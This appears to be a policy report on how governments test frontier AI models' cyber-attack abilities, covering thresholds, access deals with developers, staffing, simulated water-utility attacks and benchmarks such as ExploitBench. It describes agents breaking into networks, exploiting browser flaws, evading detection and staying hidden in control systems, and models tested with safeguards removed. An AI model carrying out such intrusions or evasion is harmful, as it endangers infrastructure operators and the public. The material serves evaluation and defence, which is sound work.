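In June 2026 a White House order gave US agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to determine when a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, according to the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026),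 warned that keeping the process secret may let the government widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public.

Providers of the most advanced models can voluntarily use the EU's code of practice to comply with the AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* explains. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that providers must define measurable risk tiers in advance, based on their models' capabilities, but can decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Companies therefore choose where to set their own thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines "cyber offense" partly as significantly lowering the barriers for attackers or significantly increasing the impact they can achieve. An evaluator using this definition would still need to decide what "significantly" means.

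### What can go wrong with a threshold

A developer can test a model long before outsiders see it and can quickly revise a threshold when the tests become too easy, but it loses money when a threshold delays a release. OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold, decided that Astra had reached it and judged its own safeguards sufficient. In this case the company applied the rating even though this caused delays. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company needed an approach extending beyond its existing framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. Revision may well be necessary, but a company that can rewrite a threshold as its models approach it could also use a rewrite to weaken the threshold.

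A government has no product to sell and can use intelligence about attackers. But if it keeps the threshold secret, outsiders can't tell whether it treated two companies alike. It could avoid most of this problem by publishing the threshold's definition and keeping only the test tasks secret, which would still prevent developers from training models on the answers.

An evaluator could replace "many hardened systems" with a list of twenty widely used products, specify the current version and standard protections of each, and require working exploits for at least five within 48 hours and a fixed token budget. Five is arbitrary, but people can debate it before the test, and two laboratories that run the test will know whether they disagree about the model or the definition.

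Another choice is whether to measure what a model can do alone (absolute ability) or how much it helps human attackers (uplift). Absolute ability is simpler to test, because the model either breaks into the target or doesn't. But the test may miss a model that makes human attackers far more effective even though it can't finish an attack alone. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects to the High threshold on these grounds. The objection is only partly right, since OpenAI gives automation as one example of how a model might remove bottlenecks. But its examples still steer evaluators towards testing models alone.

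Uplift is a closer measure of harm, but it depends on what the model is compared with. Suppose a skilled intruder needs 40 hours to break into a utility, and three successive models cut this to 30, 22 and 16 hours. Each saves 25% to 27% compared with the tools available just before it, so none reaches a threshold of 50%, although together they cut the work by 60%. The third model does cross the threshold if evaluators measure every model against the original 40 hours. Over time, however, that fixed comparison becomes a worse measure of what a new model adds, because attackers already have the older ones.

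A single threshold makes the decision simple but gives little warning. Several thresholds let a government prepare in stages, provided they are far enough apart. OpenAI went from its first model rated High to its first rated Critical in about seven months, which is far too little time to replace a utility's pump controllers. For equipment that slow to replace, the first threshold has to be low enough that models reach it well before they can do serious damage.

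### Three tests for the water utility

Suppose a criminal group wants ransoms from as many utilities as possible, and a hostile state wants to be able to stop this utility's pumps during a crisis. Both attackers go through the same five stages, but they have difficulty at different stages. The entries below are assumptions that an evaluator would check against incident reports and with engineers.

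| Stage | Criminal group | Hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Scans many utilities for old flaws; cheap | Studies the utility, its contractor and its equipment; slow but affordable |
| Foothold | Uses a stolen password or a known flaw; cheap | Uses the same methods, or a zero-day if necessary |
| Privileges | **Bottleneck:** needs a skilled person for each victim | Routine for its staff |
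| Movement | **Bottleneck:** the same person must find the important files and backups | **Bottleneck:** must reach the control system and stay hidden for months |
| Effect | Locks files with ready-made software; cheap | **Bottleneck:** needs people who understand the pumps and their controllers |

For the criminals, the evaluator would test whether AI makes more attacks affordable. An agent starts on a billing clerk's computer in each of twenty simulated networks and tries to reach the file server and its backups. It uses a cheap open-weight model and a freely available harness, like the attackers NCSC described. Suppose a skilled person costs £1,000 per attempt and succeeds half the time, so each success costs £2,000. An agent that costs £50 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time costs £250 per success. Although the agent fails more often, a criminal would get eight times as many successes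 for the same money, unless its failures alerted the victims. If the evaluator had set the threshold at one-fifth of the human cost per success, or £400, this agent would have crossed it.

To find out whether AI makes attackers more capable, the evaluator could recruit people who are skilled at attacking office networks but know little about pumps. Half would have a leading model and half only ordinary tools. Each person would try to stop a pump in a simulated pumping station and keep it stopped for an hour while an operator tried to restart it. The threshold might be a 30-percentage-point difference in success rate between the groups. If the difference were large, states that have good hackers but few control-system specialists would gain the most from AI.

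The remaining test checks whether an agent can keep its access without instructions. The agent would start in the office network, cross to the control system through the server that copies pressure readings, and try to remain there for 30 days with no contact from outside. Defenders would watch with the tools a small utility can afford. The evaluator might set the threshold at three undetected runs out of ten. An agent that reached the pumps in an hour but set off every alarm would fail this test, though it would do well in a test of speed. That is the right result when the attacker aims to stay hidden until a crisis.

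## Legal authority, access to models, staff and facilities

An evaluator could begin one of the water utility's three tests almost immediately, since it needs only a cheap open-weight model and the evaluator's own simulated networks. The test that gives skilled hackers a leading model is harder to arrange, because only the developer can supply that model before release or without safeguards. Governments have obtained such models in different ways. The EU has the strongest legal powers so far, while Britain and the United States have done much of the testing.

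### Permission to attack

Breaking into a computer without authorisation is a crime under Britain's Computer Misuse Act and the main American hacking statute, 18 U.S.C. 1030. An evaluator can authorise an attack on its own equipment, but needs the owner's consent before testing an AI agent on a working utility's systems. The American statute exempts lawfully authorised intelligence work, which may help the National Security Agency (NSA) but not a civilian standards institute. The US executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but adds no exemption for testers.

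### American agreements, orders and promises

CAISI has no legal power to require developers to share their models, so it relies on agreements with them. It signed the first, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, bringing the total to five companies. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Amazon and Meta, which both publish their own cyber thresholds, were not among the five.

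The June 2026 order created a second voluntary route. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies. The order states that the scheme does not authorise compulsory licences or permits for new models. According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), the White House finished the detailed framework by its August deadline. As of 10 September, it had still not published it, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

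The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if a major developer declines to join, if the definition of a covered model is narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The order relies on existing funds, and the briefing found it unclear how agencies would pay for the new work.

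Developers still have reasons to cooperate. TechTarget suggests that participation may be an unofficial requirement for companies with government contracts. The administration has also stopped releases by other means. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. Such pressure can give government evaluators access to a model, but it doesn't determine how long they keep it or which version they receive.

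In September 2026, six companies signed a separate accord with President Trump. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). An auditor hired by the company may check whether it follows its own procedures, which is a different test from a government team using the company's model to attack a simulated waterworks. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

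Some members of Congress want testing to be compulsory. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). The Congressional Research Service lists a 2025 bill that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a 2026 discussion draft that covers security testing of frontier models. By early December, Congress had not enacted either proposal or any later bill on frontier AI.

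### Britain's three weeks without access

AISI also depends on developers' consent, and in September 2026 it lost some of its access because the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber policy. A senior official said the US wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. Anthropic had already held back a model called Mythos 5.1. This was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model to AISI (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

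On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, and The Straits Times carried the story in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the British government confirmed in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

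The interruption lasted only a few weeks, but OpenAI's Astra went from "confirmed Critical" to limited release in two days. A three-week gap can easily cover the whole time an early warning would be useful.

A British law might not have prevented it. Parliament could require developers to submit a model to AISI before selling it in Britain, but an American company whose own government had told it not to would have to disobey one government or stay out of the British market. A law would be more useful against a developer that simply found testing inconvenient.

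Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that build the most powerful models. In October 2026 the government was still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). The AI minister said the government would legislate "wherever necessary". For now, ministers are considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would better protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks. They are also considering ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. These proposals would help AISI learn what goes wrong after models are released, but its access to models before release remains voluntary.

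### The EU's power to insist

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model's source code or to the model through the developer's programming interface. If the developer refuses, Article 101 allows the Commission to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

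The power has limits that matter for cyber testing. The Commission can use it when the information it has requested is not enough to judge a provider's compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. These conditions suit investigations better than routine tests of every new model. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so how early the Commission can step in is open to dispute. The Act leaves national security to the member states, so the Commission would be badly placed to run tests based on secret knowledge of attackers.

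| Arrangement | Status in early December 2026 | What a government evaluator gains | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | In force with five developers | Access before and after release | No legal penalty |
| US executive order | In force; framework complete | Up to 30 days with a covered model | No legal penalty |
| White House accord | Signed; first deadline 31 December | No direct access; companies hire auditors | No legal penalty |
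| UK arrangements | In force by consent | Access before release, when offered | No legal penalty |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since 2 August | Access the Commission can insist on | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Bills in Congress | Not law | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |

The voluntary agreements have so far done more for early warning than the EU's power has, because they have given evaluators access to unreleased models dozens of times. The EU's power is more valuable when a developer wants to hide a poor result, since the developer can withdraw from a voluntary test but risks a large fine if it refuses to cooperate with the Commission.

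### What access has to include

To measure what a model can do, evaluators need a version that doesn't refuse requests. NIST says developers "frequently" provide CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. Evaluators also need the version the public will get, to measure how much work it would take an attacker to get past the safeguards.

Testing models on long attacks can be expensive because each attempt uses a great deal of text. If an attempt on a simulated network used 100 million tokens (the units of text that models read and write), and the developer charged an average of $5 per million, the attempt would cost $500. Ten attempts on each of 20 tests would cost $100,000, and testing 40 models this way would cost $4 million. Developers can waive the charge, but the evaluator then depends on the company under test for how much testing it can do. If a developer also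 lets the evaluator run only one agent at a time, the evaluator can't finish sooner by spending more.

The developer wants to protect the model's files and the details of how it works. The evaluator may want to hide the test, since a task based on a hostile state's methods could reveal what the intelligence services know. If the model runs on the developer's computers, every instruction in the test passes through them. If it runs in a government building, the developer has to trust the government with the model. The Congressional Research Service points out that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems would also create a target for attackers.

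CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, which keeps the government's test tasks secret if the developer agrees to install its model there. Under the June order, access can come with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and disclosure. The condition on use matters to developers, who might otherwise wonder whether an agency that hacks foreign networks would keep the model for its own operations. In March 2026, CAISI also began working with OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). In principle, a sealed computing environment could run the private model on the secret tasks and release only the scores, but evaluators would lose some of the detail they need to tell a real success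 from a lucky one unless they could also read the logs.

### What a 30-day window rules out

TechTarget reported that an earlier draft of the June order gave the government 90 days of access to each model. The final version gives it at most 30 days, and the period ends when trusted partners receive the model. Whether that is enough time depends on what evaluators have ready when access begins.

The table uses AISI's two weeks of work on one harness and the five months it took to build the Zero Energy test environment. The other rows are worked examples based on the water utility's tests and on Astra's 29-hour attack on a browser.

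| Work | Time needed | Possible in 30 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the harness for a new model | About two weeks | Yes, but it takes half the window |
| Make ten attempts on each of five hard targets, at 30 hours per attempt | 1,500 hours of running time | Yes, if ten agents can run at once (just over six days) |
| See whether an agent can stay hidden for 30 days | 30 days | Only if every run starts on the first day |
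| Compare skilled people with and without the model | Several weeks, including recruitment | Only with people recruited in advance |
| Build a new test environment | Five months | No |

A short access window is most likely to prevent the test that compares hackers working with and without the model. Suppose 20% of hackers could stop the simulated pump with ordinary tools, and access to the model raised that to 50%. The evaluator would need about 39 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Finding 78 skilled hackers who are free in the same month is difficult, and some would need security vetting before they could use an unreleased model. An evaluator who has to skip this test will report what the model can do alone and will have to guess how much it helps human hackers.

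Evaluators with a short window also don't have time to repeat a test if they discover on day 25 that a faulty tool caused most of the failures. The developer may keep training the model, so the released version differs from the one tested. CAISI's agreements include access after release, which solves part of the problem. Evaluators can run the slow tests then, though attackers may already have the model.

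### The people a test needs

Suppose an agent stops the pump in four of ten attempts. An offensive security specialist, someone who breaks into systems with permission, reads the logs and finds that one success used a default password the test's builders had left in by accident. An AI engineer finds that the harness cut off two of the failed attempts too early. A control-system engineer points out that in a real pumping station a local controller would have restarted the pump within a minute. A statistician adds that even if all ten results were sound, the true success rate could be from about 12% to 74%. An analyst with security clearance knows whether any hostile group has been studying that make of controller. If any of these specialists were missing, the evaluators could publish a figure that misleads the water industry.

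AISI has more than a hundred technical experts, according to Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. They study many risks besides cyber attacks. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. CAISI has the smaller budget even though most of the leading developers are American. But it can borrow staff from other agencies, and its $10 million doesn't include what the NSA spends on testing.

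Any government has difficulty competing on pay for technical staff. In 2025, AISI advertised technical posts at £65,000 to £145,000, which is high for the British civil service. That December, OpenAI offered $555,000 plus shares for a head of preparedness, the executive in charge of its work on severe risks. One executive's pay is a poor guide to ordinary salaries, but it gives some idea of the competition AISI faces. The June order required the US government's personnel office to expand a scheme for hiring cybersecurity specialists. Governments also want these specialists for defence. In Britain, two pilot projects using frontier AI have helped find and fix more than a thousand possible weaknesses in government systems, and ministers are extending the programme.

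A cyber evaluation team could be fairly small, with 20 people: six offensive security specialists, five AI engineers, two control-system engineers, two statisticians, three cleared analysts and two people to run the computers. At the midpoint of AISI's advertised range, £105,000, their salaries would total £2.1 million a year, or about £2.7 million if pensions and taxes added 30%. This estimate covers one team working on one kind of risk, and the team would have little spare capacity if two developers released models in the same week.

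### Computers and practice networks

When an evaluator tests a closed model, the developer's computers usually do most of the computing. To test an open-weight model, the evaluator needs its own AI chips, because sending the tasks to a commercial host would reveal them. The evaluator also needs separate computers for the practice targets, enough copies of those targets to run many attempts at once, and containment that keeps an agent from reaching the internet. If the tasks are secret, it needs a classified facility as well.

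Building the targets takes people away from running tests. If four engineers had worked full time on Zero Energy for its five months, the environment would have taken 20 person-months, or one month's work for the entire hypothetical team of 20. AISI has spared its own staff some of this work by using an outside company to build a range. Ranges also go out of date as software makers fix flaws and models improve. The budget has to cover replacements, or evaluators will soon be testing new models on networks that all of them can beat.

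Simulating control systems adds the cost of engineering expertise that office networks don't require. A simulated billing server behaves much like a real one because it can run the same software, but a simulated pump is only as good as its engineers' knowledge of water pressure, valves and emergency controls. In the United States, that knowledge is concentrated in places such as Idaho National Laboratory, which has tested the security of industrial equipment for many years. A civilian AI institute would do better to draw on that expertise than to hire its own team.

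### A civilian institute or an intelligence agency

A civilian institute can hire people without security clearance, work openly with universities and publish its methods so that others can find mistakes in them. Developers may also be more willing to give it their models. NIST describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI.

Openness and independence can disappear quickly, though. ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The government dismissed one director within days of hiring them in April, and the successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared officials might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the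 president could bring the centre more attention and money.

AISI's move to the Cabinet Office could help when several departments need to act on a test result. It also puts AISI closer to ministers who want to attract AI companies to Britain. In either country, the best protection would be a published rule about who can delay or change a report, which matters more than a change of department.

An intelligence agency knows more about real attackers and already has cleared staff and secure buildings. The June order relies heavily on the NSA. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the agency has the expertise and access to catch an error. It proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors. These centres work for the government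 under contracts that restrict outside business, don't depend on developers for money, and already have secure facilities.

The proposal would protect the assessment from commercial pressure more than from pressure within government. The NSA sponsors one of the centres it names, at the Institute for Defense Analyses. An extra assessor would also use up part of the 30 days. It might be better for the outside centre to check the tests and the threshold before any model arrives, then review a sample of decisions afterwards.

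### Who does what in Washington

The US tried to divide the work in an October 2024 national security memorandum. President Biden told the civilian institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, to lead voluntary testing of unreleased models, and told the NSA to develop classified tests of whether models could increase offensive cyber threats. He gave the Energy Department the equivalent job for nuclear and radiological risks.

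It is unclear whether the 2024 memorandum still stands. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025. In June 2026 he issued his own national security memorandum on AI, which deals largely with getting advanced models to national security staff and securing data centres. The Congressional Research Service's account of these documents doesn't mention the 2024 memorandum. Its status makes little practical difference to cyber testing, because the June order gives the NSA a similar job and more authority.

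CAISI convenes the TRAINS taskforce, which brings together experts on AI and national security from several agencies. When NIST announced it in November 2024, the members included the Defense Department and the NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, and the Department of Homeland Security with its cyber agency, CISA. NIST said in May 2026 that evaluators from across government could take part in CAISI's tests and regularly gave feedback through the taskforce. This gives a centre with $10 million inexpensive access to control-system engineers and intelligence analysts, but their employers can call them back in a crisis, when the evaluators would need them most.

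The June order gave CISA a role in designing the voluntary framework and told it to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools. It also made CISA part of a Treasury-led clearinghouse that checks newly found software flaws and coordinates fixes. Yet Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the White House had left CISA out of public discussions of this new task force. Experts told Geller that without CISA the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. A small water utility, for example, might not learn that a model had broken into equipment like its own.

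For infrastructure, it makes the most sense to divide testing between a civilian institute and an intelligence agency. The institute would hold the agreements with developers and run every test that doesn't depend on secrets. The intelligence agency would add tests based on what it knows about hostile states. A cyber agency that works with infrastructure operators every day would help choose the targets for the tests and pass warnings on to the operators. Britain is already close to this arrangement with AISI and the NCSC, though AISI has no legal right to access the models.

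### In-house work and contractors

Contractors can supply rare skills quickly. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, including a separate contract on cyber offence. This let the Commission prepare for its new powers without first hiring a large team of hackers.

Few firms can do this work, and some of them also work for the developers. Irregular, for example, tested Astra for OpenAI. A firm that hopes for more work from a developer has a reason to avoid offending it, even if its staff are honest. A government can reduce this problem by hiring contractors to build networks and write tasks while its own employees run the final tests and judge the results. It also needs at least a few employees who could have built the range themselves, or it won't notice when a contractor has made the range too easy.

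### Minimum requirements

Before it tests a leading model's ability to attack infrastructure, a public body should have:

- a signed agreement or legal power that gives it the model before release and allows repeat tests afterwards;
- written consent from the owner of every system that the agent may attack;
- one version of the model without safeguards and one as customers will receive it;
- at least 30 days with a nearly final version, and permission to run ten or more agents at once;
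- terms that protect the developer's secrets and stop the developer from reading classified tasks;
- test networks that are finished before the model arrives, including one with an industrial control system;
- offensive security specialists, AI engineers and a statistician on its own staff, with control-system engineers and cleared analysts promised by name from other agencies;
- enough public money to pay for the model's use if the developer won't;
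- an outside group with access to the logs and the authority to challenge the result;
- a named agency that will receive any real software flaw the agent finds.

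## Testing separate skills, by models alone and by people with AI help

A public body can start with short automated tests of one skill at a time. These tests need no volunteers or simulated company, so evaluators can run them on every new model, even within a 30-day access window. They show how well a model handles particular parts of an attack, but not whether it can combine them.

### Hacking puzzles graded by difficulty

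A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained hacking puzzle. Its builder sets up a small target with a deliberate weakness, such as a website with a faulty login page, and hides a string of characters (the flag) where only a successful attacker could read it. The agent gets access to the target, some tools and an instruction to find the flag. A program then compares the agent's answer with the real flag, so nobody has to judge whether the attack worked.

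AISI has 96 short tasks, which it grades by the experience a person would need to solve them. To compare new models with older ones it uses 70 of the tasks, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Level | Experience typically needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
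| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

The model gets five attempts at each task, and AISI reports its average success rate at each level. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on tasks that both models solved every time. At Opus's price, all 70 tasks would cost about $1,100, though the harder ones probably cost more.

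No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

In one respect, even an expert-level puzzle is easier than a real break-in, because the target is known to have a weakness. Someone attacking the water utility's remote-login server could spend days on it and find nothing to exploit.

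Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets at each task. AISI's average gives the chance of success on a single attempt, while some developers count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives both figures for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If all the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, four attempts would have solved about 96% (1 − 0.441^4). Sol must therefore have failed many of the same tasks repeatedly. A criminal who pays for repeated attempts may gain much less than this calculation suggests.

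### ExploitBench and the steps from a crash to full control

Many tests of exploitation are pass/fail, and some count crashing the target program as a pass. A crash can interrupt a service, but an attacker usually wants to run their own code on the machine, which is much harder. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the work of getting from a crash to running code into steps and records how far a model gets.

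ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome and several other browsers. The agent receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the fix that removed it, so the test measures how well a model exploits flaws but not how well it finds them. An attacker is in the same position when studying a published fix to attack people who haven't installed it.

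The 16 steps fall into five groups: reaching the faulty code, triggering the flaw, gaining limited control over memory inside the browser engine, extending that control beyond the engine's protective barrier, and running code of the agent's choice. To check whether an exploit can read protected memory, for example, the grading program puts a random number there and requires the exploit to return it. The program repeats each check three times with different values, and the exploit has to pass every time. An agent can't earn credit by guessing or claiming success, and the grading needs no human or AI judge.

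Each attempt ends after 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley limited turns because a time limit would penalise models with slow servers, and a spending limit would penalise expensive models.

In results published in May 2026, Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the 41 flaws to run its own code. None of the eight publicly available models did so in the standard set-up, although GPT-5.5 did once with OpenAI's own harness. A pass-or-fail test would have scored all eight at zero in the standard set-up, but Lee and Brumley could see large differences among them. Four could often trigger a flaw but rarely gained any control. The other four gained control inside the engine on 10 to 16 flaws but mostly failed to get past the barrier. Evaluators could use these partial results to judge how close a model is to a threshold before it crosses it.

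The test is automated but can still be expensive. Mythos Preview cost an average of $204 per attempt, so three attempts at each of the 41 flaws would cost about $25,000. The same 123 attempts would cost about $100 with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that never got beyond triggering a flaw.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

In July 2026, AISI and CAISI used ExploitBench to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its files by 27 July. Once the files were public, nobody would be able to withdraw the model. The institutes published their assessment on 23 July.

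UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier. But Kimi K3 didn't achieve full control through any of the 41 flaws, whereas the most capable models did so through 20 on average. Its score came entirely from partial credit, equivalent to about five of the 16 steps for each flaw. Someone who saw only the percentage might wrongly conclude that the model could exploit a third of the flaws.

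Even with zero successes on the 41 flaws, the model's true success rate on similar flaws could be as high as about 7% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), assuming the 41 were a random sample of them. That could be enough for an attacker with many flaws to try.

CAISI normally combines results from several tests to place models on one scale, where an extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task would have about a 91% chance if it gained 400 points. Kimi K3's position on this scale was less certain than other models' because Moonshot's hosting limited what the institutes could run, and they could use only ExploitBench for the estimate.

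The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for the comparison. Kimi K3's safeguards were on but didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. It completed an attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, although it scored zero for full exploits. Attackers can breach a weakly defended network with much simpler methods than they need against a modern browser, so the network result is probably more relevant to a water utility with old software and two IT staff.

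Any reassurance from the July test was brief. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, performs about as well as Anthropic's June model, Claude Mythos 5, on three newer simulated networks.

### How tests wear out

A test becomes saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their results no longer show which is better. This can happen well below 100% if mistakes in some tasks make them impossible. A test becomes contaminated when a model's training data includes the tasks or their answers, so that its score partly measures memory. Evaluators can address saturation with harder tasks and contamination with tasks that weren't in the training data.

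Saturation affected the public argument about Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many cyber tests. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that many of those tests were nearly saturated and that some comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Newer tests, including ExploitBench, showed a clear difference between the two models' ability to develop exploits.

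GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the public version of ExploitBench in September, less than four months after the test was released, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39% on the new version.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
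|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench rebuilt from June–August 2026 flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench, one attempt | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| SRE-Bench, within four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |

OpenAI also changed the test's scoring and targets, so the drop from 100% to 39% can't all be attributed to memorised answers. The original test gave partial credit for each step and combined the results of five attempts, with full marks if any one of them ran the attacker's code. The rebuilt version measures whether the agent can run its own code, and it includes official Chrome releases as targets. Since 39% of 20 flaws is 7.8, the score is probably an average over repeated attempts. OpenAI also warns that some of the 20 flaws may not allow this kind of attack, so a perfect score may be impossible.

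The rebuilt test gives a better comparison of the two models, though the size of Astra's lead depends on the turn limit. Sol's score rose from 5.5% to 11.5% in runs that hit fewer limits, which reduces Astra's lead from about sevenfold to a little over threefold.

During the test, Astra also found and used two zero-days. This is strong evidence that it wasn't relying only on remembered exploits.

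The new version will also become less useful, since the software flaws it uses are public and future models may train on them. To prevent this, an evaluator could replace the flaws every few months with ones disclosed after the newest model's training data ends. The sets would differ in difficulty, so the evaluator would need to run at least one older model on every new set for comparison.

### Why evaluators keep some tasks private

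Keeping tasks private prevents contamination for longer. Irregular, the company that tested Astra for OpenAI, has private challenges that involve unfamiliar network protocols, custom encryption and several flaws that the agent has to combine. Models can't have read published solutions to these, but they now solve some that no model could solve before, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*.

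Models can score near the maximum on a test even when its tasks come from private software. SRE-Bench draws its tasks from 19 privately developed programs, and Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts when OpenAI first added the test to its published evaluations.

Private tests are also harder for outsiders to correct, and faults found in two public tests show why this matters. ExploitGym is a collection of known flaws in browsers, operating systems and other programs. Its creators told Epoch AI that only about 60% to 70% of the flaws in the original set let an attacker run code. If that share also applies to the slightly smaller set OpenAI used, Astra's 42.4% is about two-thirds of the highest achievable score. OpenAI also found that the grader in SEC-Bench Pro, a test of finding flaws, couldn't reliably determine whether an agent had found the intended flaw, so the company improved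 the grading and told the maintainer.

A government evaluator could let a cleared outside group check its secret tasks. It could also give each model public and private tasks of similar difficulty. If older models did equally well on both sets but a new one did much better on the public set, contamination would be the most likely explanation.

### Which skills Astra has

One overall score can hide a weakness that matters to a particular attacker. Irregular's Atomic Challenges, a set of 22 short tasks, test three skills separately. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's average success rate was 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for Sol, and 100% in simulated network attacks, up from Sol's 94%. Astra averaged only 52% in evading detection, almost the same as Sol's 51%.

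This weakness may not matter to a criminal who locks the water utility's billing files overnight, when nobody is watching, but it would hinder a hostile state that needs to stay hidden until a crisis. If the state had to pass three independent checks with a 52% chance at each, it would go undetected only about 14% of the time. However, with 22 tasks spread over three skills, the evasion score must be based on only a few tasks, and none of them can last as long as a real espionage operation.

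Irregular also tested Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. The company sorts the challenges by expected difficulty.

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and Sol's success rate barely changed across the first three difficulty levels. Expert predictions of difficulty are evidently a poor guide to how difficult a task will be for a model. This is a problem for any threshold that depends on expert-level tasks.

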